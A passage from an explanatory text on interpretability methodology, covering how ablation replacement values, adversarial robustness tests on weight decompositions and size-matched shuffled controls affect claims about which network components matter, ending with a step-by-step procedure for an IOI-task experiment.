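Geiger and colleagues also point out that Z is only a switch and doesn't represent the values that a concept can take. An ablation can therefore help establish whether a model uses a concept, but not how. They find that the same three-variable summary covers causal scrubbing. Donors in causal scrubbing must match the original input on a chosen feature, but the summary still applies because the method never intervenes on that feature in the simple model.

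Miller and colleagues are right that the question has to come first, but a clear question can still rule out some ablations. In their sports example, donors that always named a different sport produced 0% accuracy, which is a poor measure of how well the model does without knowing the athlete. A question can also be clear when no replacement answers it. The a-times-b task doesn't need information from a, for example, but zeros, averages, random donors and the best constant all make it look as if it does.

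### Claims that survive many replacements

A researcher can require a claim to hold under many replacements instead of looking for a single neutral one. If a set of parts contains everything that matters on an input, then removing any selection of the other parts, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Removing all of them at once is just one of these tests, and a claim can easily pass it by accident. For example, removing the +1 and −1 nodes together leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it.

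Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this requirement into a method for splitting up a network's weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

where piece c responds to the input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. A separate network estimates how important each piece is on the current input, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by some m_c between g_c and 1. A piece with g_c = 1 stays intact, while one with g_c = 0 can keep any share of its strength. Training lowers the importances as far as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's, both for random choices of m_c and for choices that an adversarial search makes in order to do the most damage.

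The test is this strict because a lookup table could pass the weaker one. Such a table would have a separate piece for every training input, each producing the right output by itself and marked as important on that input only. With all other pieces removed, the table would match the model perfectly, though it would have nothing to do with how the model works. It would fail the stricter test because leaving a few of the supposedly irrelevant pieces switched on would ruin the output.

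Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of roughly 10,000 active pieces mattered at each token. Randomly scaling the others raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did much more damage, raising the KL divergence from the original model to 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. So the claim that the other pieces don't matter holds for typical removals but not for the worst ones.

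Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a description of a model should have to be robust to every possible removal. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant parts each shift a logit by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing a random half of the parts typically changes the logit by about 0.05, but an adversary that removes all the parts pushing upwards, and no others, lowers it by 5. No reasonable description of the model would list all 10,000 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general rule for how much robustness to demand, but suggest covering the removals a researcher might realistically want to make. When measuring robustness, they also made the adversary use the same settings for a whole batch of text, which limits how much it can exploit noise on a single input.

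The method only partly avoids the problem of replacement values. Removing a piece changes the matrix's output on an activation A by −(v_c · A) u_c, which is the same as setting that piece's contribution to zero. Zero is therefore still the reference point, even though Bushnaq and colleagues say that working with weights avoids having to choose a baseline for activations. The method reduces the problem by also testing values between zero and the piece's full contribution.

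For activations too, the variety of replacements matters more than their number. In Redwood Research's backup example, resampling revealed M2's role, but zero and mean ablation both hid it.

### A random control of equal size

Any replacement also disturbs the network by changing an activation, and some places in the network are more sensitive to this than others. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* measures the effect of the disturbance with a control. If mean ablation changes a block's output by Δ, the control keeps the original output and adds a copy of Δ with its entries shuffled. This disturbance has the same length and enters at the same place, but its direction is random.

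In one image classifier, the most harmful ablation of a block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while the shuffled control, a meaningless disturbance of the same size, lowered it by 1.29 points. The block had also received the largest disturbance of any in the model, but a standard analysis would have called it the most important. The same control can detect real content. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary transformer for images, some ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls did.

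Equal damage doesn't prove that a block's information is useless, because deletion and disturbance could do the same amount of damage by coincidence. Ablating all six attention blocks of the first classifier together caused a drop of 20.58 points, compared with 4.22 when each block was shuffled separately and 7.81 when every block used the same shuffle. The blocks carry information that the model depends on, but removing one at a time hardly shows it.

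### A procedure for one experiment

The steps below use the claim that the S-Inhibition Heads supply the position signal on the IOI task.

1. Name the question and predict the result. Here the question might be whether the rest of the model can choose the right name without the signal. The prediction for pure deletion is again an even split between the two names.

2. Pick the replacement that fits the question.

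| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| How well could the rest of the model do without this component's information? | The least harmful constant |
| What would it take to produce the behaviour from nothing? | Zero |
| Which components carry what varies across these prompts? | Averages or random donors from the same prompts |
| Which components carry one particular feature? | A donor that differs only in that feature |

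3. Run a second replacement that gives up a different condition. A constant and a matched donor make a good pair, whereas two constants can share a fault. Disagreement need not mean that one of them is wrong. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities, and constructs cases in which patching any one of several components is enough to switch the answer although the model doesn't need any single one of them.

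4. Add random controls that match the size of each change. Shuffle the change in the heads' output several times, since one shuffle can be unrepresentative, and compare the average damage with that of the real ablation. For a group of heads, also try the same shuffle in every head.

5. Measure the departure from natural states. Compare the distance between the ablated state and the nearest natural ones with the usual distance between natural states, both at the heads and in later layers. This describes the intervention but can't certify it, as the experiments with planted pathways showed. Averages should come from the inputs under test. When the MambaVision experiments switched to larger images, averages from the new images revealed an effect of 0.23 points beyond the controls, while averages left over from the smaller images hid it completely.

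6. Report every result, including the ones that disagree, along with the spread over individual prompts. If the constant produces an even split and the matched donor produces the wrong name, both results support the claim about the position signal. If the constant also produces a confident wrong answer, it is probably acting as a signal itself, and the size of the drop says little about how much the heads matter. If a shuffled control does as much harm as either replacement, the experiment has shown that the model is sensitive at that point, but not yet that the heads carry the position.
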